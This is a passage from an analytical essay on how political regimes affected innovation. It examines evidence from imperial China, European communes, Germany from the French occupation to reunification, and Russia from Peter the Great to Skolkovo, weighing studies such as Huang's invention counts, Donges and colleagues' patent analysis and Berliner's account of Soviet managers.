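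No single order ended Chinese seafaring, despite the popular story. Zheng He's expeditions followed established routes for diplomatic purposes, so cancelling them may have been a sensible saving. The dynasty's founder had restricted private overseas trade in 1371, decades before he sailed, but officials could not enforce the ban. Chinese merchants kept trading abroad, and the government legalised much of this trade in 1567. Only the state could afford huge fleets, so emperors could start and stop building them at will. The episode fits the prediction that a centralised country's policy changes sharply with its ruler, but it is poor evidence that China lost an important innovation.

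On Conversations with Tyler, Mokyr mentions China's sophisticated eleventh-century clocks, which later disappeared. Around 1090 the official Su Song built a water-driven astronomical clock about twelve metres tall for the Song court. Invaders carried it off after taking the capital in 1127, and the court failed to build a replacement. No emperor had banned such clocks, but the court was their only important customer. In Europe, hundreds of towns, churches and princes bought mechanical clocks from the fourteenth century onwards, so clockmaking could survive the loss of any one customer.

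### Counting Chinese inventions

Yasheng Huang, an MIT professor, set out to replace such stories with numbers in *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023). He and his colleagues spent six years turning Needham's volumes and a history by the Chinese Academy of Sciences into a database. Huang told an audience at Jesus College, Cambridge, that it contains 10,350 inventions from the fifth century BC to the nineteenth century AD, all weighted equally. He measures inventiveness in each period by dividing the number of inventions by the population.

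The score peaks between about 220 and 580, after the Han dynasty fell and before the Sui dynasty reunified the country. In ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*, an interview about the book, Huang calls this China's "European moment". States fought each other, governments changed constantly, able people moved around and no single ideology prevailed. In a 2025 talk at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, *Reframing the Needham Question*, he dated the start of the decline to the late sixth century, about a thousand years earlier than most historians do.

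Huang considers the civil service examination, or *keju*, which the Sui established, an important cause of this decline. It drew ambitious men into one career, where they advanced by mastering approved texts, and it left few independent groups that could challenge the emperor. With Clair Yang, Huang found that family background had no effect on marks in the first two rounds, which were anonymous. In the final round, where the emperor presided and knew the candidates' identities, those from rich families did worse. Huang and Yang infer that emperors avoided appointing men with power of their own. These results are good evidence of how the examination protected the throne, but they do not show that it reduced invention. Huang also credits the examination with spreading literacy.

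The timing is a problem for Huang's explanation. The Tang dynasty, which followed the Sui, awarded its most prestigious degree to only about thirty men a year and still filled most offices from prominent families. Examinations became the main route to high office under the Song, several centuries after the decline he describes began. In a lecture that Stanford's China centre, SCCEI, summarised in *Lessons of History* (2023), Huang dated the most inventive era more broadly, from the fourth century BC to the sixth century AD. That period is also awkward for his explanation, because China was a unified autocracy under the Qin and Han for roughly four hundred of those years.

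Dividing the number of inventions by population causes further problems. If the population doubles and the number of inventions rises by half, Huang's score falls by a quarter, even though the country is gaining new techniques faster than before and everyone can use them. The population figures are also least certain around the score's peak. Official registers counted about 56 million people in 157 and 16 million in 280, partly because weakened governments had lost track of many households. Historians correct for this, but a small error in the correction could move the peak.

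The Song dynasty (960–1279) ruled most of China and greatly expanded the examinations. Its subjects developed movable type, gunpowder weapons and the navigational compass. Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Li estimate that China led the world in living standards during the first half of the dynasty. Huang accepts that the Song challenge his thesis, but replies that the earlier period of division still ranks first when he gives important inventions more weight, and that lively commerce may explain some of the Song's creativity. The Song also had dangerous neighbours. The dynasty paid two northern states for peace and in 1127 lost the north of its territory to a third, against which its armies used gunpowder. The Song record therefore fits the theory that rivalry between states promotes innovation better than the theory that intellectual freedom does.

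According to Mokyr, almost none of the innovations Needham listed date from after 1400. By then the Mongols and the Ming had narrowed the examination to a single school of Confucian thought, so this later stagnation fits Huang's explanation better than the sixth-century decline does. But Needham was especially interested in things the Chinese did first, and these were bound to become rarer once Europe took the lead.

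### European cities under communes and princes

Serafinelli and Tabellini (2017), in *Creativity over Time and Space*, avoid some of these problems by comparing European cities with one another and with their own past. They collected data on 21,906 people in the arts, humanities, science and business, born between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries, who had entries in Freebase, a public database that drew heavily on Wikipedia. For each city and century, they counted notable births per 1,000 inhabitants. To measure immigration, they also counted notable people who died in the city but were born elsewhere. They then looked at what happened when a city became a commune, meaning that it gained a council or similar body able to limit the power of a bishop, lord or king.

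Before cities became communes, their notable births showed no unusual trend. Afterwards, these births rose by about a quarter of the average within the same century, and further in the next. A newly rich merchant class might have caused both the new institutions and the births, so Serafinelli and Tabellini also used an instrumental variable, the share of other cities in the region that were communes. Communes spread in regional waves, often because an overlord had died or a king was weak. With this method, the estimated increase was about 47 per cent, or 1.4 extra notable births per city per century. A second instrument, based on how early and for how long a city had been exposed to the medieval Church's ban on cousin marriage, gave a similar result. Communes also attracted about 70 per cent more notable immigrants than other cities.

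Neither a city's population nor the real wages of its skilled workers predicted where clusters of notable people would form. Genoa was rich for centuries but little known for its art, while Florence flourished artistically in hard times. Writers, composers, architects and immigrant businesspeople were exceptions, and tended to follow population growth. Population and wages are crude measures of wealth, but the finding counts against the idea that free cities were creative only because they were rich.

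Communes were oligarchies of merchants, bankers and landowners, so the study does not measure the effect of democracy. The notable people it counts include actors and novelists as well as engineers. In Britain, however, cities with more notable people also produced more of the lesser-known mechanics who took out patents.

J. Bradford De Long and Andrei Shleifer compared regions of Western Europe between 1000 and 1800 in *Princes and Merchants* (1993). They found that for every century under an absolutist prince, a region's urban population fell by about 100,000 people relative to a region without one. They suggest that princes taxed to maximize revenue, while governments that answered to merchants cared more about general prosperity. This is evidence about commerce and secure property, but only weak evidence about innovation, especially since Serafinelli and Tabellini found that larger cities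 were not more creative for their size.

Tabellini later wrote *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025) with Mokyr and Avner Greif. According to Stanford FSI's summary, weak kinship ties in Europe led unrelated people to form guilds, universities and self-governing towns, or communes, while in China clans served much the same purposes and helped autocracy to consolidate. If so, the form of government was partly a result of older differences in family life, and those differences may explain some of its apparent effect on innovation.

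### Coal and colonies

Kenneth Pomeranz gives politics a much smaller role in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He argues that the lower Yangzi region, the richest part of China, was about as prosperous as England until the second half of the eighteenth century. Both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. England escaped this shortage because it had coal close to its workshops and could import sugar and cotton that enslaved people grew in the Americas. China's largest coal deposits were in the north-west, far from the Yangzi workshops. Pomeranz calculates that by 1830 Britain would have needed over 23 million acres of pasture, more than all its farmland, to replace its American cotton with wool. If he is right, centuries of imperial rule had not held back China's most advanced region, which leaves much less for politics to explain.

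Mokyr replies that European ships and weapons made the colonies possible, so Europe's technical lead must have come before them. He asks why nobody in Delhi founded a "Western Europe Company" to exploit Europe's divisions, as the British East India Company exploited India's. He also doubts the comparisons of living standards. Broadberry and his colleagues estimate that by 1750 the gap between China and Europe was already so large that even the Yangzi region could not have matched the richest parts of Europe.

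Coal and knowledge were both necessary for steam power. Early engines burned so much fuel that they were profitable mainly at coal mines, which supports Pomeranz, but they also depended on recent discoveries about vacuums and air pressure, which supports Mokyr. Coal and cotton cannot explain the rise of modern science in Europe, which was Needham's original question, because Galileo and Newton published their main work before Britain had steam engines or much American cotton.

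### Rivalry between states and freedom within them

Europe was divided within its states as well as between them. In *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*, Heller reprints a passage in which the historian Walter Scheidel lists conflicts between church and state, rulers and lords, and cities and magnates. Rivalry between states and freedom within them often went together, so it is hard to tell what each contributed to innovation.

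Absolutist France had plenty of rivals and few checks on its king. Louis XIV brought the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens and the Italian astronomer Giovanni Domenico Cassini to his academy, where Jean Picard measured the size of the Earth with reasonable accuracy for the first time. So an autocrat competing for prestige could pay for excellent science. Serafinelli and Tabellini also found that becoming a state capital was associated with a 130 per cent rise in notable immigrants, a larger rise than for becoming a commune. But in 1685 Louis outlawed Protestant worship, and well over 100,000 Protestants left. Rivalry between states did not prevent this mistake, but it helped some of the talented people he drove out to continue their work elsewhere. Within weeks, the ruler of Brandenburg, also an absolutist, invited the Protestants in. Denis Papin, a French Protestant who had assisted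 Huygens in Paris, went on to build a model steam engine in Germany.

Comparisons among European cities mainly measure the effect of freedom, because all the cities belonged to the same continent of competing states. But Serafinelli and Tabellini note that self-governing cities competed for merchants and talent and took in exiles, so some of their gains may have come at other cities' expense. China's centuries of division come closer to testing the effect of rivalry alone. Its rulers were autocrats, but none could enforce a doctrine everywhere, and if Huang's counts are sound, that was enough to encourage invention. No large unified state before 1800 had free institutions but lacked serious rivals, so the effect of freedom without rivalry cannot be observed.

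Rivalry also led to destructive wars. The Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648 killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands. In *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) counts only 60 to 70 years between 1500 and 2000 in which Europe had no major conflict, and he calls fragmentation a "knife-edge problem" because it can lead to disasters such as the outbreak of war in August 1914. Unity carried risks too. Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng argue in *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018) that China's lower taxes let its population grow faster than Europe's in peacetime, but that its population was more vulnerable to sudden collapse, much as Sah's theory of centralised risk predicts.

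## Germany under successive regimes, 1794 to the present

China and Europe differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of government. Germany allows narrower comparisons. In just over two centuries, Germans have lived under princes, a French occupation, an empire, a short-lived republic, the Nazi dictatorship, a communist state and the present democracy. More than once, two regimes have ruled different parts of the country at the same time.

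### The French occupation

In the late eighteenth century Germany consisted of hundreds of territories, and most of them protected established producers. Guilds of master craftsmen decided who could practise a trade, and sometimes kept out labour-saving machines. Anyone who wanted to open a factory needed a licence from the ruler, who could refuse. In the countryside the largest landowner was often the mayor, judge and head of the local police.

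French revolutionary armies invaded the Rhineland in 1794 and soon held all German land west of the Rhine. Napoleon later took control of much of northern Germany. The French abolished guilds and serfdom, let peasants acquire the land they farmed, and introduced the Code civil, which made citizens equal before the law. When they withdrew in 1813, they had ruled west of the Rhine for 19 years, and their reforms there survived. Elsewhere they had mostly ruled for three to seven years, and returning German rulers reversed some of the changes.

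Donges, Meier and Silva (2021), in *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation*, treated the French occupation as a natural experiment. Germany had no national patent records before 1877, so they used data on 881 counties from 1890, 1900 and 1910. They measured innovation as patents per million inhabitants, counting only patents renewed for at least ten years. The renewal fee rose every year, which gave owners good reason to let worthless patents lapse. To measure institutions, they averaged the number of years since each of the four French reforms. By 1900, the Rhineland had had the Code civil for 98 years. Serfdom had ended there 102 years earlier, the old system of landholding 96 years earlier and the guilds 105 years earlier, so its score was 100.25.

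Enterprising places might have chosen to reform early, so a simple correlation between this score and patents would not show that reform increased patenting. Donges and colleagues therefore used the length of the French occupation as an instrumental variable for the score. Each extra year of occupation was associated with 1.6 more years of reformed institutions. Compared with no occupation, 19 years of it raised patents per head by 122 per cent of the national average. The increase was 264 per cent in chemicals and electrical engineering, the advanced technologies of the time, and 80 per cent in all other fields. Counties that had reformed early because of the French also sent more exhibits per head to the world's fairs of 1876 and 1893, so the difference was not only in how many patents they filed.

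Equality before the law and the end of the guilds seem to have mattered more than the freeing of the peasants. The four reforms usually came close together, so Donges and colleagues could not measure each one separately and relied on indirect evidence. The effect on patenting was stronger in towns than in the countryside, and 19 years of French rule raised patents by firms by 189 per cent but patents by individuals by only 57 per cent. If the rural reforms had mattered most, the opposite pattern would be expected. The effect was also confined to regions with trade courts, whose judges specialised in business disputes, which suggests that the new law helped most where merchants could easily use it. The comparison of firms with individuals is the best of this evidence. The comparison of towns with the countryside is weaker because towns already patented more, so the same proportional gain would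 look larger there.

This evidence holds only if the French did not pick the most promising regions. Donges and colleagues argue that France wanted a buffer against Prussia and Austria. Coal deposits, rivers, large cities and other features from before 1789 explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in the length of occupation, and distance to Paris explains another 20 per cent. In a column for VoxEU, they also point out that after Napoleon's defeat Prussia wanted to annex the Kingdom of Saxony, which was then one of the most prosperous parts of Germany and had never been occupied by the French. Britain and Austria objected, so Prussia received the Rhineland and Westphalia instead, and these regions later became more innovative than Saxony.

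In *The French revolution and German industrialization*, Kopsidis and Bromley (2015) had already disputed the history behind the reform scores, which come from an earlier study of German cities by Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors. They argue that 31 of the 57 reform dates in that study are wrong, mostly in ways that make unoccupied Germany look backward. Prussia, for example, declared an end to serfdom in 1807 and let almost anyone start a business from 1810 or 1811. By their dates, reformed institutions had been in place by 1850 for an average of 32.8 years in the occupied territories and 32.0 years in the unoccupied territories east of the Elbe. They add that only about 5 per cent of Germans lived under French rule for more than six years, and that coal explains the location of German industry better than French occupation does.

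Donges and colleagues reply that reforms on paper often changed little. Prussian landowners kept their own courts until 1849, and in some areas they regained their police powers in 1853. In Württemberg, which Kopsidis and Bromley credit with abolishing guilds in 1828, officials in mid-century were still refusing to license a cotton mill because they wanted to protect local weavers. The effect also remained when Donges and colleagues accounted for coal. When they used their critics' dates, they still found more patents where reform had come earlier. However, the result depends on whose dates are right, because the length of occupation, their instrument for reform, hardly predicts reform with the critics' dates. The usual test of an instrument's strength gives 64 with the original dates and 3.6 with the critics' dates, and researchers generally distrust anything below 10.

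The estimate also depends heavily on the Rhineland. Without the counties that the French held for 19 years, the same test gives only 2.5. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, gives reasons to doubt that the Rhineland started at the same level as the rest of Germany. Its landlords had lost much of their power by the sixteenth century, and a mechanised spinning mill opened there in 1784. Around 1800 it had nine of Germany's 39 industrial districts, while central and north-eastern Prussia had none. After accounting for regional differences, Edwards finds that French rule had no effect on Prussian wages, tax revenue or urbanisation. He did not test patents, and Donges and colleagues still found an effect when they left out the agricultural east. The French reforms probably helped, but the Rhineland's head start may account for part of the estimate.

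Napoleon, an autocrat, brought equality before the law and freedom of trade to the Rhineland with his army, and the Prussian king's officials introduced similar reforms without holding elections. If the study by Donges and colleagues is right, it shows the value of legal equality and open markets, which both autocracies and democracies can provide. In their column, Donges and colleagues nevertheless suggest that much of the world's potential for innovation goes untapped, noting that less than half its population lives in a democracy.

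### An empire without parliamentary government

In 1871 Prussia united the German states in an empire. All men over 25 could vote for its parliament, the Reichstag, which had to approve laws and the budget. But the emperor appointed the chancellor, and no election or vote in the Reichstag could remove either. The Empire was thus not a democracy, but its rulers faced more checks than most autocrats do. These checks included courts, opposition parties and the governments of the member states.

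Under this system Germany innovated at the technological frontier, becoming the world leader in chemicals and one of the leaders in electrical engineering. By 1913 German firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. The chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and the chemical company BASF turned it into an industrial process that made cheap fertiliser possible.

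Secure property was one reason for this success. A manufacturer could take a rival or an official to court, and had little reason to fear that the emperor would seize a profitable factory. Research was another reason. Fritsch, Greve and Wyrwich (2023), in *Shades of a Socialist Legacy?*, mention universities that combined teaching with research, cooperation between public institutes and firms, and laboratories that companies began to set up in the 1870s and 1880s. The member states ran the universities and competed for professors, so a chemist whom Berlin turned down could try Munich or Leipzig. Science thus had several independent patrons within one country, much as it had earlier across Europe.

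The patent law of 1877 also helped. It gave inventors up to 15 years of protection throughout the Empire, and its rising fees led holders to drop patents that nobody was using. In chemistry it protected processes rather than products, so a firm could patent a way of making a dye but not the dye itself, and its rivals had an incentive to find another way of making it.

The Empire disproves the claim that a country must be a democracy to innovate at the frontier. It is weaker evidence against Popper's argument, because most German scientists could criticise one another freely and had the support of laws and public money. However, they had no political means of defending these conditions. In 1898 Prussia passed a law so that it could dismiss Leo Arons, a physicist who had invented a mercury-vapour lamp, from his unpaid lectureship in Berlin because he belonged to the Social Democratic Party.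 His colleagues had refused to remove him. Universities also rarely made Jews full professors. The Empire's record does not show that innovation flourished because the government was unelected. The United States and Britain, whose voters could remove their governments, were at the frontier in many other industries.

The Empire's greatest mistake was to promise Austria-Hungary unconditional support against Serbia in July 1914. The emperor and a handful of advisers made that decision, which helped turn a regional crisis into a world war. The British blockade cut German firms off from their customers, and in 1917 the United States began seizing their patents and licensing them to American companies. Elected governments also went to war that summer of 1914, so autocracies were not the only governments that could make such a mistake, but few people in Germany had any chance to stop it.

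### The dismissals of 1933

German science survived the war and the fall of the monarchy. Between 1901 and 1932, Germans won nearly a third of the Nobel prizes in science. On 7 April 1933, less than ten weeks after Adolf Hitler became chancellor, the new government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university staff. Roughly one in seven physicists and chemists and almost one in five mathematicians lost their posts. Haber, who was of Jewish descent, could have stayed because he had served in the war, but he resigned rather than dismiss his Jewish staff.

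The economist Fabian Waldinger used these dismissals to study how much scientists contribute to the people and places around them. The government dismissed people for their ancestry or politics rather than the quality of their work. Göttingen, then perhaps the best place in the world to study mathematics, lost more than half its mathematicians, while some departments lost nobody. Comparing departments before and after 1933 therefore shows what happened when good scientists suddenly left.

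In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger followed doctoral students in mathematics and measured faculty quality by how often other scholars cited their professors' work. When a department's average quality fell by one standard deviation, a large but not extreme drop, its students became 10 percentage points less likely ever to become full professors and 13 points less likely to publish their dissertations in a leading journal. But in *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts published no less after losing distinguished colleagues in their departments.

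The dismissals did damage mainly because universities lost the scientists and the students they would have trained. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 per cent of its buildings reduced it by about 0.05. The departments recovered from the bombing fairly soon after the war, but the effect of the dismissals persisted for decades because universities could not find equally good replacements.

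Other countries gained some of what Germany lost. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger studied chemists who fled to the United States. They compared American patents from 1920 to 1970 in the émigrés' fields with those in the fields of German chemists who had not emigrated to America. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent more in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, so the researchers also used the earlier specialities of all the dismissed chemists as an instrumental variable, and again found a substantial increase. Most of it came from new people entering these fields rather than from higher output by Americans who already worked in them.

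These studies are some of the best evidence for the danger of unchecked power, although they measure only science and invention, and not all dictatorships persecute scientists on this scale. Tenure and the Weimar constitution's promise of equal treatment could not protect the scientists from a government that could quickly change the law. Because the same law applied to every university, no German state could take in scientists whom another had dismissed. They had to leave the country, as the Protestants persecuted by Louis XIV had done.

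The same government built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. The army had started paying for rocket research before 1933, led by the engineer Wernher von Braun and others, and under Hitler it built a large research centre at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. In October 1942 a V-2 flew about 190 kilometres. No other country had anything like it, and after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both used German rocket engineers. Sah and Stiglitz's theory suggests that a central programme should do well at a task like this, because the goal was clear. The engines, fuel and guidance also had to work together, and every test launch quickly showed whether they did.

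However, the V-2 was a poor use of German resources. German forces fired roughly 3,000 of the rockets in seven months, mostly at London and Antwerp, and each carried about a tonne of explosive. British bombers dropped a greater tonnage on Dortmund on a single day in March 1945. The rockets killed around 5,000 people, and probably at least twice as many prisoners died in the concentration camp that supplied labour for the underground factory. The engineers solved the problem they had been given, but no parliament or free press could question whether it was worth solving. Secrecy would also have limited that debate in a democracy at war.

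The government could have paid for the rocket programme without expelling anyone, so the programme does not offset the dismissals. Some of the people it drove out also went on to work for its enemies. The physicist Hans Bethe, who lost his post at Tübingen in 1933, later led the theoretical division of the American atomic bomb project.

### Two German states, then one

After the war the western zones became a democracy with a market economy, and the Soviet zone became the German Democratic Republic (GDR), a one-party state with a planned economy. In 1990 the GDR joined West Germany and adopted its laws almost at once. *The long-lasting impact of historical shocks on innovation activity* (Fritsch, Greve and Wyrwich, 2025) uses these two changes to study how regimes affect patenting. A 2023 version of the study gives the detailed figures.

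Between 1877 and 1939, the areas that later became East and West Germany patented at about the same rate per head, excluding Berlin, which could not be divided between them. In 1991, the first year with fully comparable data, the East had 0.31 patents per 10,000 people, about one-seventh of the West's 2.14.

Patent counts from the years of division are hard to compare because the GDR's rules encouraged people to file. In 1989 the GDR registered about 4 patents per 10,000 people and West Germany 2.75, but only 3 per cent of the GDR's patents were also registered abroad, against 30 per cent of West Germany's. Fritsch and colleagues calculate that the GDR's figure would have been only 0.6 if the two shares had been the same. *Nothing new in the East?*, a working paper from Bremen, reports that earlier researchers found fewer patents per employee in the GDR than in the West in every year. The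 figures for 1991 are much more reliable for comparison because both parts of the country then had the same patent law, but the East's factories were already closing that year.

East and West Germany differed in more than their government. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, show that many social and economic differences already existed across the later border before the war. They add that the war and the occupying armies affected the two sides differently, and that a fifth of the East's population fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Innovative firms, among them the carmaker Audi, also moved west. Some of this flight was a response to communist rule and is therefore one of its effects. But the engineers who left also strengthened the West, so the gap between the two is larger than the damage to the East. The Soviet Union had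 also dismantled equipment from some 3,400 factories by 1948, which reflects defeat and occupation more than the way the GDR was governed.

Even if the two halves of Germany had been identical in 1945, differences between them afterwards would reflect central planning at least as much as autocracy. The GDR abolished most private enterprise as well as competitive elections. It also closed its border to the West, and Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to it. It devoted a slightly larger share of its spending and workforce to research than West Germany did, but its factories rarely used the patents of its main research academy, a common weakness of planned economies.

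The gap in patenting between East and West Germany widened after reunification, from 1.8 patents per 10,000 people to 4.3 by 2014, despite large subsidies for eastern research. Patenting at first rose in both parts of the country, but it rose more in the West, and after about 2007 it fell in the East. Fritsch and colleagues conclude in their 2025 article that adopting democratic institutions was not enough to bring the East up to the western level.

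The GDR planners' choice of research fields may be part of the explanation. They pushed scientists to match West German technology, and in 1991 more than 90 per cent of eastern patents were in fields where the West was also specialised. Carl Zeiss, a maker of optical instruments, split into an eastern and a western firm after the war, and four decades later the two still worked on very similar technologies. When the border opened, eastern laboratories had to compete with better-equipped western ones doing the same work. The speed of the change did further harm. Most of the large state firms closed or broke up, and Fritsch and colleagues cite estimates that only 40 per cent of the GDR's scientific staff stayed in research. Nearly a quarter of its patenting inventors took research jobs in the West. The remaining gap may therefore come from communist rule, the way it ended, or both. Present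 differences in government cannot explain it, because easterners and westerners now vote in the same elections and live under the same laws.

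## Russia since Peter the Great: inventions that did not reach the market

The GDR took its planned economy from the Soviet Union, where factories were just as slow to use what laboratories discovered. But Russia had this problem long before communism, according to *Lonely Ideas* by the American historian of science Loren Graham (2013). He argues that for three centuries Russians have been very good at developing technical ideas and very bad at benefiting from them. In his view, successful innovation needs a society that values practical invention, people with money to invest, laws that protect inventors, and a political system that encourages success, and Russia has lacked all four.

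Graham repeated the argument to Russia's business elite at the St Petersburg economic forum in 2016, telling them that they wanted "the milk without the cow". According to *Do you want milk without a cow*, published on the Russian portal Eternal Youth, he listed the light bulb, the radio, the computer and the hydraulic fracturing of oil wells as Russian inventions that foreigners turned into products. The list is generous to Russia, since inventors in several countries were working on light bulbs and radio at the same time. But his main point doesn't depend on who was first, because Russian firms could have sold these things even if someone else had invented them.

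### Modernisation by decree

Graham's three centuries begin roughly with Peter the Great, who ruled from 1682 to 1725. In 1697 he travelled west and worked in Dutch and English shipyards, then hired hundreds of foreign craftsmen and officers. After Sweden captured most of his artillery in 1700, he had church bells melted down and replaced the guns within about a year. He founded ironworks in the Urals, a school of navigation in Moscow, a state arms factory at Tula and a new capital, St Petersburg. By his death Russia had several dozen large warships in the Baltic, where it previously had none.

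Peter could do this quickly because he was copying things he had seen working and because he had forced labour. He assigned whole villages of peasants to the ironworks, and in 1721 he allowed merchants to buy serfs for their factories. The state was often the only important customer, so much of what he built depended on the ruler continuing to place orders. His immediate successors cared less about the navy, and by the early 1730s only a minority of the warships were fit for service. The Academy of Sciences, which he planned in 1724, had to recruit all its first members abroad and even brought in students from Germany.

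Peter's orders could spread a mistake widely. In 1715 he told peasants to weave linen in the broad widths that foreign buyers preferred. Many huts in the north were too small for the wider looms, and weavers there lost their living.

The Urals ironworks lasted much better than the fleet. Peter had given one to Nikita Demidov, a gunsmith from Tula, whose family built a private business on it and exported iron to Britain. Foreign sales kept the industry going without orders from the tsar. In 1800 Russia and Britain each made roughly 160,000 tonnes of pig iron, but by 1860 Russia made about 300,000 tonnes and Britain nearly 4 million. The British had switched from charcoal to coke and from water power to steam. Exporting did not lead Urals owners to do the same, since they had free timber and bound workers and so had little reason to change.

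### The arms factory at Tula

Graham's first example is the Tula arms factory. getAbstract's summary of *Lonely Ideas* describes it in 1826 as one of the finest in the world and once the largest, with 14,000 workers and advanced methods such as interchangeable parts. In 1855, during the Crimean War, British and French guns could fire three times as far as Russian ones.

Graham attributes progress at Tula to the tsar, who stopped pressing for changes once he believed that the factory had reached the world standard. Nobody else was in a position to press for them. The workers included serfs who thought of themselves as artisans, and they resisted water wheels and steam engines. Sanja Tepavcevic, reviewing the book in *Loren Graham* (2015), mentions as another cause that Russian diplomats failed to report how fast foreign arms makers were improving. A private gunmaker would have noticed this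 when customers left, but the army found out through defeats in battle.

So the idea did reach the factory at Tula, but further improvement failed. This fits the prediction that a centralised programme changes course when its ruler's interest shifts. As Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts for a foreign threat, the defeat also led Alexander II to free the serfs in 1861 and promote railways. Tula later re-equipped with imported machinery to make a rifle designed by an American.

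Electric lighting is a clearer example of a Russian invention that failed commercially in Russia. Pavel Yablochkov, a Russian engineer, patented a simple arc lamp in Paris in 1876, and within two years it lit the Avenue de l'Opéra. He then returned to Russia to sell it there, but his company failed and he died poor. Russian politics was only part of the reason, because incandescent bulbs soon made his lamp obsolete everywhere.

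### Lasers

Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, physicists at the Lebedev Institute in Moscow, shared the 1964 Nobel prize with the American Charles Townes for the work that led to the laser. The three had worked out the principle at about the same time, in the early 1950s. Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in California in 1960, and Soviet scientists had one running the following year. In 1970 Zhores Alferov's group in Leningrad made a semiconductor laser that ran continuously at room temperature, just ahead of a team at Bell Labs in the United States. Soviet scientists were at the frontier of laser research for about two decades.

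In 1961 a few engineers in California founded Spectra-Physics, one of the first companies to make lasers for sale. In 1974 one of its scanners read the first barcode at a supermarket checkout. Japanese and Dutch firms put semiconductor lasers into compact disc players in the early 1980s. The Soviet Union made lasers too, especially for its armed forces, but Basov and Prokhorov could not leave the institute to start a company, and no investor could have backed them. A Soviet patent would not have helped them either. Schroeder (1989) explains in *The Implementation and Integration of Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies* that an inventor received a lump sum with a low cap and had no exclusive right to the invention.

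The laser therefore reached only the laboratory and the army. Civilian production required a factory manager who wanted to make a new product, and Soviet managers had good reasons not to want this.

### Why Soviet managers avoided new products

The economist Joseph Berliner gave the standard account of those reasons in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1978; first published 1976). He studied the prices, rules, incentives and organisation that factory managers faced. He could not visit factories, so he relied on what Soviet officials and economists had published in the decade after 1965.

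A manager's bonus depended mainly on meeting the output target. Missing the target even slightly cost most of the bonus, while exceeding it added little to it. Installing a new machine meant stopping production, retraining workers and finding unfamiliar materials in an economy where even the usual ones were scarce. If the machine did raise output, planners raised the next target to match, which economists call the ratchet effect.

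Suppose a factory must make 1,000 pumps a month. The manager gets 60 roubles for each month the factory meets this target, plus 1 rouble for each percentage point above it, and nothing for a month below it. A better machine would cut output to 800 pumps a month for three months and then raise it to 1,100.

| Manager's bonuses, in roubles | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old machine | 720 | 720 | 720 | 2,160 |
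| Installs the new one, target stays at 1,000 | 630 | 840 | 840 | 2,310 |
| Installs the new one, target rises to 1,100 after a year | 630 | 720 | 720 | 2,070 |

The country gains 300 pumps in the first year and 1,200 in every later year. The manager loses 90 roubles and never gets them back, even if the machine works. If it doesn't, the manager may miss the target for a year. The table also shows that the bonus rule alone would only delay the manager's reward, while the ratchet removes it altogether. According to Schroeder, managers usually made improvements on their own initiative only when they could hide them from the authorities.

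In a market economy, the manager of a pump factory would also have to worry that a competitor would buy the better machine first. Berliner called this threat the "invisible foot", and the Soviet manager did not face it. Customers had to take whatever the plan allocated to them. If the factory lost money, the state bank covered the losses or wrote off the debts. Nobody could start a rival firm, because only ministries created factories, and they preferred a few large ones. An engineer whose idea the ministry rejected had nowhere else to take it, which is the situation Sah and Stiglitz warn about in their theory.

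Managers still had to report new products, and many did so by making a small change to an old one and calling it new, which also let them charge more for it. Genuine innovations took more than twice as long to introduce as in the West, and many were out of date by the time they appeared.

Soviet leaders knew all this. Liberman (1962), in *Improve Economic Management and Planning*, proposed linking bonuses to profits and letting factories charge temporarily higher prices for new products. The government adopted a weaker version in 1965 and revised it in 1968, 1973 and 1979. In 1971 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was still complaining that firms avoided innovation "as the Devil shies away from incense". Schroeder argues that the reforms failed because factories still had no competitors and still had to please the ministry rather than their customers.

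Guriev and Ickes, in *Microeconomic Aspects of Economic Growth in Eastern Europe*, report that investment rose from about 14 per cent of Soviet output in 1950 to 33 per cent in 1980, while growth in output per worker fell from 5.8 per cent a year in the 1950s to 2.1 per cent in the 1970s. On the usual calculation, total factor productivity shrank from the 1960s on. Guriev and Ickes note that it did not shrink if one assumes that Soviet machines could not easily replace workers, but growth slowed either way. The command economy had industrialised a farming country within three generations by moving people and savings into heavy industry. When it ran out of people to move, it needed better technology, which its managers had no reason to supply.

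### Skolkovo and the investors

From the late 1980s Russians could found companies again, and some became very good at it. In 1990 the physicist Valentin Gapontsev started a laser firm near Moscow that became IPG Photonics, the world's leading maker of fibre lasers. But he moved its headquarters to Massachusetts, and in 2024 the company sold its Russian business.

Russia's government wanted such companies to stay. In 2009 President Dmitry Medvedev launched a modernisation programme called "Go Russia!". The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Lessons from Russia's Dysfunctional Pre-War Innovation Economy*, identifies the programme's one tangible result as the Skolkovo Innovation Center, a technology park outside Moscow modelled on Silicon Valley. Microsoft, Samsung, Cisco and Boeing invested, and MIT became a research partner. In 2013 Graham thought that projects like this gave Russia its best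 chance yet of breaking the pattern, but he doubted they would work because they tried to improve technology without changing the society around it.

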